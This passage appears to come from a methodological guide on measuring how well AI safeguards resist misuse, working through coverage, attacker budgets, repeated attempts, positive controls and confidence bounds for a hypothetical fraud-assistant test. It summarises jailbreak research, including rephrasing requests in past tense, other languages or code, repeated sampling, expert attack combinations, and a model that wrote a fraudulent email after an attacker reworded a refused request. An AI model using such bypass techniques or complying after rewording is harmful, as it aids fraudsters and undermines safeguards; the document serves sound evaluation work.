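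Difficulty is harder to describe, and labels such as "advanced" are too vague to help a reader much. A better measure is how often a reference system, such as the same model with its filters off, complies with each prompt. If that model refuses nearly everything, the prompts may be too easy.

Finally, the report should give each category's share of the test. In the fraud company's test, each of the 60 families makes up one sixtieth, but real fraudsters are unlikely to spread their efforts so evenly. Suppose the assistant gives in to one popular trick 1 time in 20 and never to any other. Its average failure rate on the test is 0.05/60, or about 0.08 per cent, well below the 0.5 per cent limit. But if that trick accounts for a quarter of real attempts, the failure rate after release is 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25 per cent. Even if the ten variants of that trick succeed or fail independently, the testers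 have a 60 per cent chance of seeing no failure among them.

Yu and colleagues found a similar effect in published data. Claude 3 Haiku refused roughly the same share of a benchmark's requests for sexual content (80.6 per cent) as of its requests about violence and extremism (84.8 per cent). In a large collection of real conversations, however, 5.93 per cent of requests were for sexual content and only 0.79 per cent involved violence or extremism. Multiplying each category's share of requests by the share not refused gives about 115 unrefused requests per 10,000 for sexual content and 12 for violence and extremism. (The paper's main text swaps the results for these two categories, but its appendix reports them correctly.) These estimates are rough because the people in that collection may not resemble other users. But if a report gives the result for each category, readers can redo the calculation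 with their own request shares.

### What a clean result implies about other requests

Giving the shares does not help with requests that the test left out. Kaur shows why. Let Q be the mix of requests in the test, P the mix after release, and h(x) the chance that request x draws a harmful answer. The failure rate is the average of h, written E_Q[h] for the test and E_P[h] for use after release. A clean run puts an upper limit on E_Q[h] but does not, on its own, limit E_P[h].

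Suppose, for example, that the assistant always fails on one group of requests, A, and never fails on anything else. If A makes up 1 in 10,000 requests in the test mix, a test of 600 random prompts has a 94 per cent chance of including none of them and so finding no failures. If A makes up 90 per cent of requests after release, the assistant will fail 90 per cent of the time. A large enough test would find A, unless the testers had excluded it, as the fraud company excluded voice. Even a million trials without a failure would then give no evidence about how the assistant handles A.

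To get from one failure rate to the other, a company needs a linking assumption, a stated reason to think that the test mix and the real mix are related. One simple assumption is that no kind of request is more than c times as common in use as in the test. Then P(x) ≤ c × Q(x) for every request, and summing over all requests gives

E_P[h] ≤ c × E_Q[h].

If a trick makes up a quarter of real attempts and one sixtieth of the test, c is at least 15. If no other trick is more under-represented, c is exactly 15. The company would then have to show a failure rate below about 0.033 per cent on its test mix to be sure of staying under 0.5 per cent in use. Testing the popular trick more heavily would be better, because it makes c smaller. The test included no voice attempts, so Q(x) is zero for them and no value of c is large enough.

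Doctors generalise from drug trials, even though no trial includes every kind of patient, because they have reasons to expect other patients to respond similarly. Under this argument, testers in any field can do the same, as long as they state such reasons. These reasons are often weaker for language models. Kaur points to published attacks that get past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, in another language or in code. A generally careful model could therefore realistically fail badly on a group of requests like A.

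In July 2026 Kaur also measured how closely two widely used public tests resemble ordinary use. She compared AdvBench (520 harmful requests) and HarmBench (400) with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. She scored similarity in two ways. The first was based on shared words and gave rare words more weight, and the second used a neural network's representation of each sentence's meaning.

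| Comparison | Similarity by words | Similarity by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to real queries. But on measures that compare whole collections, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Passing both is therefore little evidence that a model will behave well in ordinary use.

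Kaur notes that the comparison does not show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. Most people in LMSYS-Chat-1M were using a chatbot for everyday purposes, so a set of harmful requests should look different from theirs even if it closely resembles what attackers send. To measure the distance from real attacks, researchers would need a large collection of them, and Kaur knows of no public one. This limits what the fraud company can learn from the comparison, because its claim is about attempts at fraud, not all requests. Once the assistant is in use, however, the company can compare its 60 families with its own logs of people trying to misuse it, which outside researchers don't have.

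### Building a coverage table

Test designers often don't mention coverage gaps, the parts of a claim that nobody tested. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 (34 per cent) named risks they did not cover. In 143 of the 210 (68 per cent), the model answered only a single message. The researchers describe their counts as indicative because one of them classified the benchmarks and a second checked the work.

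One paper recommends that benchmark designers list the risks they test and how, the risks they leave out, and their assumptions about how people will use the system. Its checklist has 37 items, each of which a benchmark can address fully, partly or not at all. In the paper's assessment of AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, 7 items were fully addressed, 15 partly and 15 not at all. An item counted as fully addressed only if it was clearly documented, and as not addressed if the designers seemed never to have considered it.

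The same three marks work for areas of use. The fraud company takes the rows of its table from the claim, because a list drawn from the test would contain only what the testers had thought of. It marks an area as tested if it ran the planned number of trials there, partly tested if it ran some trials but too few or too narrow a set, and untested if it ran none or has no record of any.

| Area within the claim | Status | Evidence | What is missing |
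|---|---|---|---|
| English text | Tested | 600 prompts in 60 families | Comparison with real attempts |
| The assistant's tools | Partly tested | Tools on during the run, but few prompts used them | Attacks designed around each tool |
| Other languages | Untested | None | Prompts written by fluent speakers |
| Voice | Untested | None | Spoken attacks, including accents and background noise |
| Tricks outside the 60 families | Untested | None | Open-ended attempts by people who did not write the families |

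The last row will never disappear completely. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of the 210 benchmarks as tests of known risks with prepared triggers, and only two as searches for unforeseen risks. Keeping the row in the table reminds readers that the testers drew up the list of 60 families themselves.

A row marked "tested" may still have gaps. Yu and colleagues cite research in which prompts with the single label "violent wrongdoing" included both practical planning and fictional role-play, which a model may handle differently. The row for English text should therefore link to results for each family of prompts. Testing languages, channels and tools separately can also leave gaps. Eight languages, two channels (text and voice) and four tools make 64 combinations, and a company that tests every language in text but tests voice only in English has not tested spoken Spanish. Few companies have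 the resources to test all 64. They should start with the combinations where they expect the most attempts or the largest losses, and list the others as untested.

The fraud company's claim covers every language, but it has tested only English. It can either test the missing areas or narrow the claim to English text. If it narrows the claim, it should also switch off voice and the other languages at release, so that customers don't use parts of the product that no claim covers. If it does neither, the gaps count towards a verdict of insufficient evidence, and a named person would have to accept the risk of the untested areas for the product to be released anyway.

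## Recording the attacker's budget and the strength of the test

The fraud company has marked English text as tested, but its 600 clean results show only that the assistant withstood the attacks the testers sent. A fraudster who keeps trying all night, or who learns from each refusal, may still succeed. The report therefore has to record how hard the testers tried and how likely they were to succeed if the assistant was unsafe.

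### What a budget entry contains

OpenAI asks evaluators to report turns, tokens, attempts and retries, elapsed time and the cost of running the model. A test of safeguards should also record who the attackers were and what they could see.

| Entry | What to record | The fraud company's run |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Tries at each request, including retries | One per prompt |
| Turns | Messages allowed in one conversation | One |
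| Tokens | How much text the model may process per attempt | The product's normal limit |
| Hours | Time spent preparing and attacking | No record |
| Money | Wages, fees and computing | No record |
| Expertise | The attackers' skills and experience | Company testers, no fraud specialists |
| Access | What the attackers can see and change | A customer account |
| Harness | Software that writes, sends or repeats attacks | A script that sends each prompt once |
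| Adaptation | Whether attackers change their approach after seeing an answer | None |

The entry has to match the attacker described in the claim. If the claim's budget allows a fraudster to reply to a refusal, this run has a coverage gap, because each of the 600 attacks was a single message.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines a weak attacker for testing jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards. The attacker sends one text prompt, sees one reply and cannot see the system's inner workings. The benchmark does not cover attacks that adapt over several turns or systems that use tools. Its attacks all come from existing research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Because these limits are stated, readers can tell that a good score is not evidence of how a system would fare against a persistent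 attacker.

The front page of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the testing company Gray Swan, is briefer. It describes the chemical and biological misuse tests as using single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and gives each model's "chance of a break within one attempt". The chemical figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.4 per cent. In Gray Swan's public contests, an attempt is a single user message. Anyone comparing such percentages needs to check what counts as an attempt in each test.

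### How success grows with attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At the fraud company's limit of 0.5 per cent per attempt, an attacker has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, about 39 per cent in 100 and about 95 per cent in 600.

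The number of attempts each attacker makes affects what the threshold means. Suppose the 100,000 attempts expected each year come from 1,000 fraudsters who make 100 each. An assistant at the limit gives about 500 harmful answers, which the managers agreed to tolerate, but about 390 of the 1,000 fraudsters get at least one. If one script is enough to cheat many victims, the company may prefer to set the limit per attacker rather than per attempt. The report should say which kind of limit it uses.

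Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed the effect of repeating requests on a small, old model, Llama 2-7B. They gave it 50 harmful requests in plain words. A judge scored the answers on how specific and convincing they were, and found none harmful. They then sent each request 100 times without changing a word, and the judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Models usually generate text partly at random, so one refusal doesn't guarantee another. Some of the increase may be judging error, since the judge had 100 chances per request to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one.

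The number of tries can change which attack looks stronger. Against another model, one method beat a second by 32 percentage points when the first could collect up to 25 answers per request and the second only one. When both could collect up to five, the second method led by 50 points. The researchers had also rearranged the first method's search, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

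Real attempts are not independent, partly because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose an assistant always answers the same 1 in 200 requests and refuses the rest, so its average failure rate is 0.5 per cent. A fraudster who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 0.5 per cent chance of success, but one who tries 100 different requests still has a 39 per cent chance.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models less extreme cases by letting the chance of success vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. The chance of never succeeding at a request then falls much more slowly with repeated attempts than in the simple formula. For example, a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 19.9 has an average of 0.5 per cent but concentrates the risk in a few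 requests. The chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts at one request is about 33 per cent, compared with 99 per cent under the simple formula.

Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. In the contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8 per cent of the messages broke a model's safeguards. If everyone had sent the average of more than 1,200 messages, each with an independent 2.8 per cent chance of success, practically everyone would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people did, with an average of 133 breaks each. Many of the others may have sent just a few messages, but the average rate per message is still a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do.

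Attackers can succeed more often than the formula predicts if they learn from refusals, or less often if the provider closes suspicious accounts. The formula helps show why the number of attempts matters, but a test should let its attackers behave as real ones would.

### Why a rising curve gives only a lower limit

In capability tests, the length of each attempt can matter as much as the number of attempts. OpenAI cites a gain of up to 59 per cent, with no plateau at 100 million tokens, from AISI's tests on cyber ranges (practice networks for simulated attacks).

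Newer data are more mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined five models on The Last Ones, a 32-step range. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Mythos Preview, at a high one.

A curve that is still rising gives only a lower limit on what the model can do, because some failures come from running out of tokens and the curve doesn't yet show where it will level off. The cut-off affects long tasks most. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed a test capped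 at 10 million.

McFadyen and colleagues test for a plateau by subtracting the score at half the token budget from the score at the full budget, then dividing by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30). This gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, and they call growth weak if it is below 1 percentage point. Suppose a model scores 40 per cent at 50 million tokens and 43 per cent at 100 million. The gain is 3/0.30, or about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the report should call 43 per cent a lower limit. To count as a plateau, the score would have to rise by less than 0.3 points over that last doubling.

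On some tests, more tokens barely raise scores. Raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points on average on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points. But a flat curve applies only to one way of using the budget. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit revised answers on HealthBench and counted the best one, the share above a fixed mark rose by 14 points. A report should show the whole curve and say what the model could do with its tokens, including whether it found out when an answer was wrong.

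### What skill and money buy

An attacker's skill can matter more than the number of attempts. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models from four companies for the research organisation FAR.AI. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known attack techniques and 500 chosen by one experienced tester. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one area, such as chemical threats.

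| Model | Successful random combinations | Successful expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (2%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The researchers also estimated what a universal jailbreak would cost an attacker who searched at random. This attacker tries each combination on 8 requests, drops it unless at least half succeed, and tests the remaining combinations on about 100. The researchers multiplied the price of an attempt by the number of attempts per combination and the number of combinations needed, and adjusted for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick expose only one weakness. For chemical threats, the estimated cost against Grok 4.5 was $102. Without the 8-request check, it rose to $719, so a report that gives a cost also has to describe how the attacker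 searches.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers could give only a lower limit of about $14,200 in each area, at 95 per cent confidence. That limit assumes the attacker uses their toolkit and excludes attacks that adapt to the model's answers. A universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol exists, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

The fraud company can make a simpler estimate by dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If 0.5 per cent of attempts succeed, a fraudster needs 200 on average to get a harmful answer. If each attempt costs 5 cents in time and fees, the answer costs $10, which is little protection if it can earn the fraudster thousands of dollars.

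### How a weak attacker flatters the target

Testers often use one AI model to attack another, and they can mistake the attacking model's failures for resistance in the target. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) first used an ordinary model, GPT-4, as the attacker, and it refused about 85 per cent of requests to write attacks. If the fraud company had used such an attacker, only about 90 of its 600 attacks would have reached the assistant, but recording each refusal as a clean result would have kept the reported total at 600. An assistant that fails 1 time in 100 has a 40 per cent chance of showing no failures in 90 independent attacks, but only a 0.2 per cent chance in 600.

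Owiredu-Ashley then trained a model to attack. In early runs of up to 30 turns, it tended to drift from its goal after about 15 and began thanking the target for its thoughtful replies. Owiredu-Ashley therefore limited the main experiment to 10 turns and instructed the attacker to stay on task. The attacker still refused three times, all in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that model faced fewer attacks than it otherwise would have.

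The attacks succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations, three of them on the first message. In the fourth successful attack, GPT-5.2 refused to write a fraudulent email, then wrote one after the attacker reworded the request. A test limited to one message would have recorded that conversation as a success for the safeguards. The experiment included only one conversation for each model and objective, so its results can't be used to rank the models, but they show why testers should also read the attacker's side of the log.

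Some attacks make a target look safer than it does without an attack. In the MLCommons benchmark, attacks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent, but three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have failed to understand the altered prompts, or may have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. A real attacker who noticed this would go back to the plain request, so testers should run the plain requests too and report both results.

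### What a failed attack is worth

Testers can't establish how strongly a clean result supports safety just by pointing out that their attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe systems, because it might succeed almost as often against safe ones. A safe system can still fail occasionally, since the failure rate allowed for a safe system is rarely zero and the judge may flag a harmless answer by mistake.

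Kaur uses two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that the testing procedure finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in a safe system. If n independent runs of the procedure all find nothing, the evidence factor (the probability of that result from an unsafe system divided by its probability from a safe one) is

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

A smaller factor is stronger evidence of safety. Kaur also expresses the factor in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe. The number of bits is n × |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|.

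If a procedure has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failed run gives a factor of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, so that result is nine times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, the factor is 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, and the result is only one and a half times as likely from a safe system.

| q₁ | q₀ | Failed runs | Evidence factor | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.17 |
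| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.13 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Any number | 1 | 0 |

Five failed runs of the second procedure are therefore slightly weaker evidence than one of the first, although both procedures succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe systems. These rates are illustrative. In the earlier example, where a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a delay, a company needs a factor of 0.01, which would take three failed runs of the first procedure or twelve of the second.

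The same formula applies to the fraud company's prompts. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 0.5 per cent and "safe" means 0.25 per cent, the clean result would give a factor of (0.995/0.9975)^600, or about 0.22, even if all 600 prompts were independent. A single failed run with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 would be stronger evidence. The company may gain more from a better attack than from another few hundred prompts of the same kind.

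### Measuring the test with a positive control

To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the fault. The fraud company could take a version of its assistant that it knows will help with fraud and attack it ten separate times, using the same procedure and budget as for the release version. If nine attacks succeed, its estimate of q₁ is 0.9, with a wide margin of error. If none succeeds, the test has missed a known fault, so a clean result on the release version is very weak evidence that the fault is absent.

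Even the weakest attack will succeed against a model that helps with anything, so using one as the control makes q₁ look close to 1. A better control fails about as rarely as a system just outside the company's limit. The control should also react to testing as the target does. If the target behaves better when it recognises a test and the control does not, q₁ will be too high and the clean result will seem more valuable than it is.

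Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a system that the testers have good reason to consider acceptable. If they can't find one, Kaur recommends using an upper limit for q₀, which can only understate the evidence of safety. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their tests succeed against those models.

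### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

Each prompt in a fixed list of unrelated prompts can count as a trial. When an attacker adapts, the whole campaign is one trial, because its messages depend on one another. Suppose the fraud company hires five specialists, who each send 100 messages and choose each message based on the last answer. The company has run 5 trials, not 500. If a specialist starts with a bad idea, all 100 of their messages may fail for the same reason.

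If q₁ and q₀ describe whole campaigns, using n = 500 instead of n = 5 overstates the evidence in bits by a factor of 100. Kaur considers this the most likely way to misuse the formula in the evaluator's favour. A new trial uses a different person or random seed and carries nothing over from earlier trials. If the five specialists exchange tips each evening, they are closer to one team running one long campaign.

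Five trials can still be strong evidence if the specialists usually succeed against the positive control and rarely succeed against a safe system. But the company has to give them the same limit of 100 messages for the control and the release version. If they had 100 messages to break the control and only 10 to break the release version, the measured q₁ would be too high for the 10-message test.

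## Choosing repetitions and computing confidence intervals

Suppose for now that the fraud company's 600 prompts were independent and that the judge missed no failures. The testers can then use a pocket calculator to work out an upper limit on the assistant's failure rate from the clean result.

### The exact bound for a clean run

As with repeated attacks, an assistant with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

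(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 600, the bound is 0.498 per cent, just under the company's threshold of 0.5 per cent. The shortest clean run that would have met the threshold is n = 598.

The 95 per cent confidence level describes the method. If the true failure rate were above 0.498 per cent, fewer than 5 per cent of such tests would find no failures. The probability that this particular assistant's failure rate is below that limit need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test.

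The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, which gives about 0.5 per cent for 600 trials. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. The approximation is slightly too high, and it gets worse in small samples. For 10 trials it gives 30 per cent, while the exact bound is 26 per cent.

Drug-safety staff also apply the rule to subgroups such as age groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For the fraud company, each family of ten prompts is a subgroup. Ten prompts with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent on that trick, so the report can't call a family safe just because it produced no failures.

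The formula also helps with planning. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use the example of a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31 per cent of patients. To show with 90 per cent confidence that an added treatment brings the rate below 31 per cent, a pilot study needs seven patients, all of whom must keep their hearing. They accept a relaxed standard because a mistake at this stage only leads to another trial, a second check that a company about to release a product doesn't have.

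Some software reports a two-sided 95 per cent interval by default, which leaves only 2.5 per cent above the upper limit. For 600 clean trials, that limit is 0.61 per cent, so the company would miss its threshold. The company may use the one-sided bound of 0.498 per cent because its claim specified one in advance. But a report that gives only "95 per cent confidence" doesn't show which bound was used.

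The plan also leaves little room for failures. A single failure in 600 trials would have raised the bound to 0.79 per cent. A company that wants to be able to pass with one failure has to plan for 947 trials from the start.

### More prompts or more answers to each prompt

The company collected one answer to each prompt. Five answers to each would have made 3,000, and the formula gives a bound of 0.1 per cent for n = 3,000. Whether that bound is valid depends on why answers differ.

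Suppose the assistant always treats a given prompt in the same way. The four extra answers then repeat the first, and the company still has 600 trials. At the other extreme, every prompt has the same small chance of failure and luck decides each time, so 3,000 answers really are 3,000 trials. Real systems lie somewhere in between. With k prompts and m answers to each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

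between-prompt variance / k + within-prompt variance / (k × m).

Collecting more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first term data noise and the second prediction noise. It notes that most evaluations have to count data noise, because people care about the model's ability in general, not just on those particular questions.

Extra answers help find prompts that fail occasionally. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 safety prompts on two small open models, first with 5 answers per prompt and then with 150.

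| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts seen to fail, 5 per prompt | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts seen to fail, 150 per prompt | 1,554 | 290 |

Collecting thirty times as many answers barely changed the overall failure rate, but it doubled the number of prompts known to be dangerous for one model and more than tripled it for the other. Some of that increase may be false positives, since the judge also had thirty times as many chances to flag a harmless answer. Teams should therefore write more prompts to estimate a failure rate, and repeat existing prompts to find weaknesses to fix.

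Repeating every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model to predict which of the clean prompts would fail later. The 10 per cent of prompts it ranked most likely to fail contained 25 per cent of Qwen's hidden failures and 19 per cent of Gemma's. Picking clean prompts that resembled ones that had failed worked nearly as well for Qwen. The fraud company has no failures to learn from, but it could use failures from the run with its filters off. It should exclude any failures it finds this way from the failure rate, because it searched where failures were likely.

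The number of repetitions needed also depends on the question. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging a prompt by a single answer gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 answers for about 8 per cent of prompts. It recommends at least three answers for benchmarks and ten for deployment decisions. But a majority vote is the wrong standard for fraud, because an assistant that writes the scam email 3 times in 20 would count as safe. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates for a single prompt stabilise after roughly 20 to 50 answers. Even then they are fairly imprecise, since 50 answers without a failure only put an upper bound of 5.8 per cent on the prompt's failure rate.

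Repeated runs also show whether a system fails on the same tasks each time, which a single run can't show. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two agents with the same accuracy may differ in this way. Engineers can find and fix failures that recur on the same tasks, but when an agent fails on different tasks in each run, nobody can predict which it will fail next.

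### An unclear unit: the Claude 2 model card

Evaluators who use repetitions have to state in the report what they counted. Kaur gives an example from the model card that Anthropic published with Claude 2 in July 2023. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported that in four cases the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal.

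Four of 328 prompts, or 1.2 per cent, produced at least one harmful answer, with a 95 per cent two-sided interval from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. This interval is sound for the rate per prompt, but users receive answers, and the card did not include the number of harmful answers among the 1,640 generated. According to the card, about half of the model's answers were harmful in one of the four cases. If each of the other three had between one and five harmful answers, the total was between 5 and 18, or 0.3 to 1.1 per cent of answers. The upper figure is more than three times the lower one, and reporting the number of harmful answers would have given the exact rate.

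The problem is not confined to 2023. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the disclosures gave the information needed to judge whether the trials were independent.

### When prompts succeed or fail together

The fraud company's prompts come in 60 families. Each family has ten versions of one trick, so their outcomes are unlikely to be independent. Statisticians call such groups clusters and measure the dependence with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. It ranges from 0, where one prompt's outcome doesn't help predict the others in its family, to 1, where all ten succeed or fail together.

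With clusters of size m, the variance of the measured rate is larger than for independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give the same precision. If ρ is 0.1, the company's design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and its 600 prompts give the same precision as 600/1.9, or about 316, independent ones. Putting 316 into the formula for a clean run gives a bound of 0.94 per cent, almost twice the threshold.

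Kaur warns that this is a rough method. The design effect corrects a variance, and the exact bound assumes a whole number of independent trials, so combining them has no firm justification. A beta-binomial model handles the dependence directly. It gives each family its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution like the one used earlier for repeated attempts, and calculates the chance that all ten prompts in a family are clean. With an average rate p and ρ = 0.1, that chance is the product of

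1 − 9p/(9 + i), for i = 0, 1, …, 9.

The testers raise this product to the power 60, for the 60 families, and find that the result is 0.05 when p is 0.71 per cent. In this model, ten clean variants provide as much evidence as about seven independent prompts, while under the rough method they count as only five.

| ρ | Bound by the rough method | Bound by the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
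| 0.01 | 0.54% | 0.52% |
| 0.1 | 0.94% | 0.71% |
| 0.3 | 1.83% | 1.15% |
| 1 | 4.87% | 4.87% |

The company had only two trials to spare, so even a correlation of 0.01 puts it over the limit. Whether its clean run supports the claim now depends on ρ, which testers can't estimate from that run. They estimate ρ by comparing how much outcomes vary between families with how much they vary within them. When every outcome is the same, both variations are zero, and the calculation becomes zero divided by zero.

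The value must come from somewhere else. Published figures range enormously:

- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has groups of about 45 questions, each group based on one rule. Its average ρ across 30 models was about 0.9. The design effect was about 40, the whole benchmark was worth roughly 130 independent questions, and the margin of error on a typical score grew from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.
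- *Who Gets Named* (2026), on which people language models mention by name, collected 20 answers to each prompt and measured a ρ of 0.258. Its 2,400 answers were worth 407.
- *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on a benchmark with 14 subjects of about 859 questions each. The median ρ was only 0.001, but in clusters that large it was enough to produce a median design effect of 1.88.

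None of these tests is about fraud, so they offer little help in choosing between 0.01 and 0.3. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) finds dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks, so zero, at least, is a poor default. The company's best source is probably its own run with the filters off, or a positive control that fails some of the time. Even that value may not carry over to the finished product, because a filter that misses one whole family would make failures more clustered there than in the bare model. It would be sensible to report the bound for a range of values, as in the table, and say which one the company relied on and why.

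Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. Under the formula, their effective sample size approaches 1/ρ as their number grows, but never exceeds it. If ρ is 0.5, a thousand answers to one prompt count as at most two independent answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured this effect for AI judges that rated the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

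The fraud company would do better to invent new tricks than to add variants of old ones. If ρ is 0.1 and every trial is clean, the beta-binomial model gives a bound below 0.5 per cent with 86 families of 10, which means writing 260 more prompts. If the company keeps its 60 families and adds variants, it needs 18 in each, or 480 more prompts. Inventing a new trick takes longer than rewording an old one, which is presumably why test sets have so many variants.

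### How many clean trials a rare harm requires

The same arithmetic shows which claims a test could support. Kaur calls it false certification when a system with an unacceptable failure rate produces a clean run. The table gives her figures for four failure rates and the same calculation for the fraud company's limit of 1 in 200. The last two columns use the evidence factor to compare the system with one that fails half as often.

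| Unacceptable failure rate | Clean trials for a false-certification risk under 5% | To cut the odds of "unsafe" tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | 918 | 1,836 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

These figures assume that trials are independent, so more trials are needed when they are clustered. Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 would complete them without a failure 59 per cent of the time.

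The cost of a trial determines where the table stops being practical. At 5 cents an attempt, the fraud company could run 299,572 prompts for about $15,000, but it would never think of that many independent tricks. For agents, cost becomes the limit sooner. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) notes that a single task in some agent benchmarks uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. At $200 a task, 2,995 clean trials would cost about $600,000.

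Even 100,000 trials without a failure, the maximum assumed earlier, would only put an upper bound of about 1 in 33,000 on the failure rate. If a harm would be intolerable at a rate of 1 in a million, the developer needs a more discriminating attack or other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks a skill needed to cause the harm.

For rare harms, one failure is far more informative than a clean run. Suppose testers run 520 prompts to learn whether a system fails 1 time in 10,000 or 1 time in 20,000. A clean run lowers the odds of the higher rate by less than 3 per cent, while a single failure almost doubles them. For common harms, a single failure can be evidence for the lower rate. A system that fails 1 time in 100 should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one lowers the odds of that rate, compared with 1 in 200, by a factor of nearly seven.

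### Comparing two systems takes more trials

So far the company has tried to show that one system stays under a fixed limit. Developers often want to show that a new version is safer than the old one, which is harder because both rates are uncertain and the difference between them may be small.

Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Kaur calculated it for eight public test suites, assuming that one model fails 1 per cent of the time and the other 0.5 per cent.

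| Suite | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

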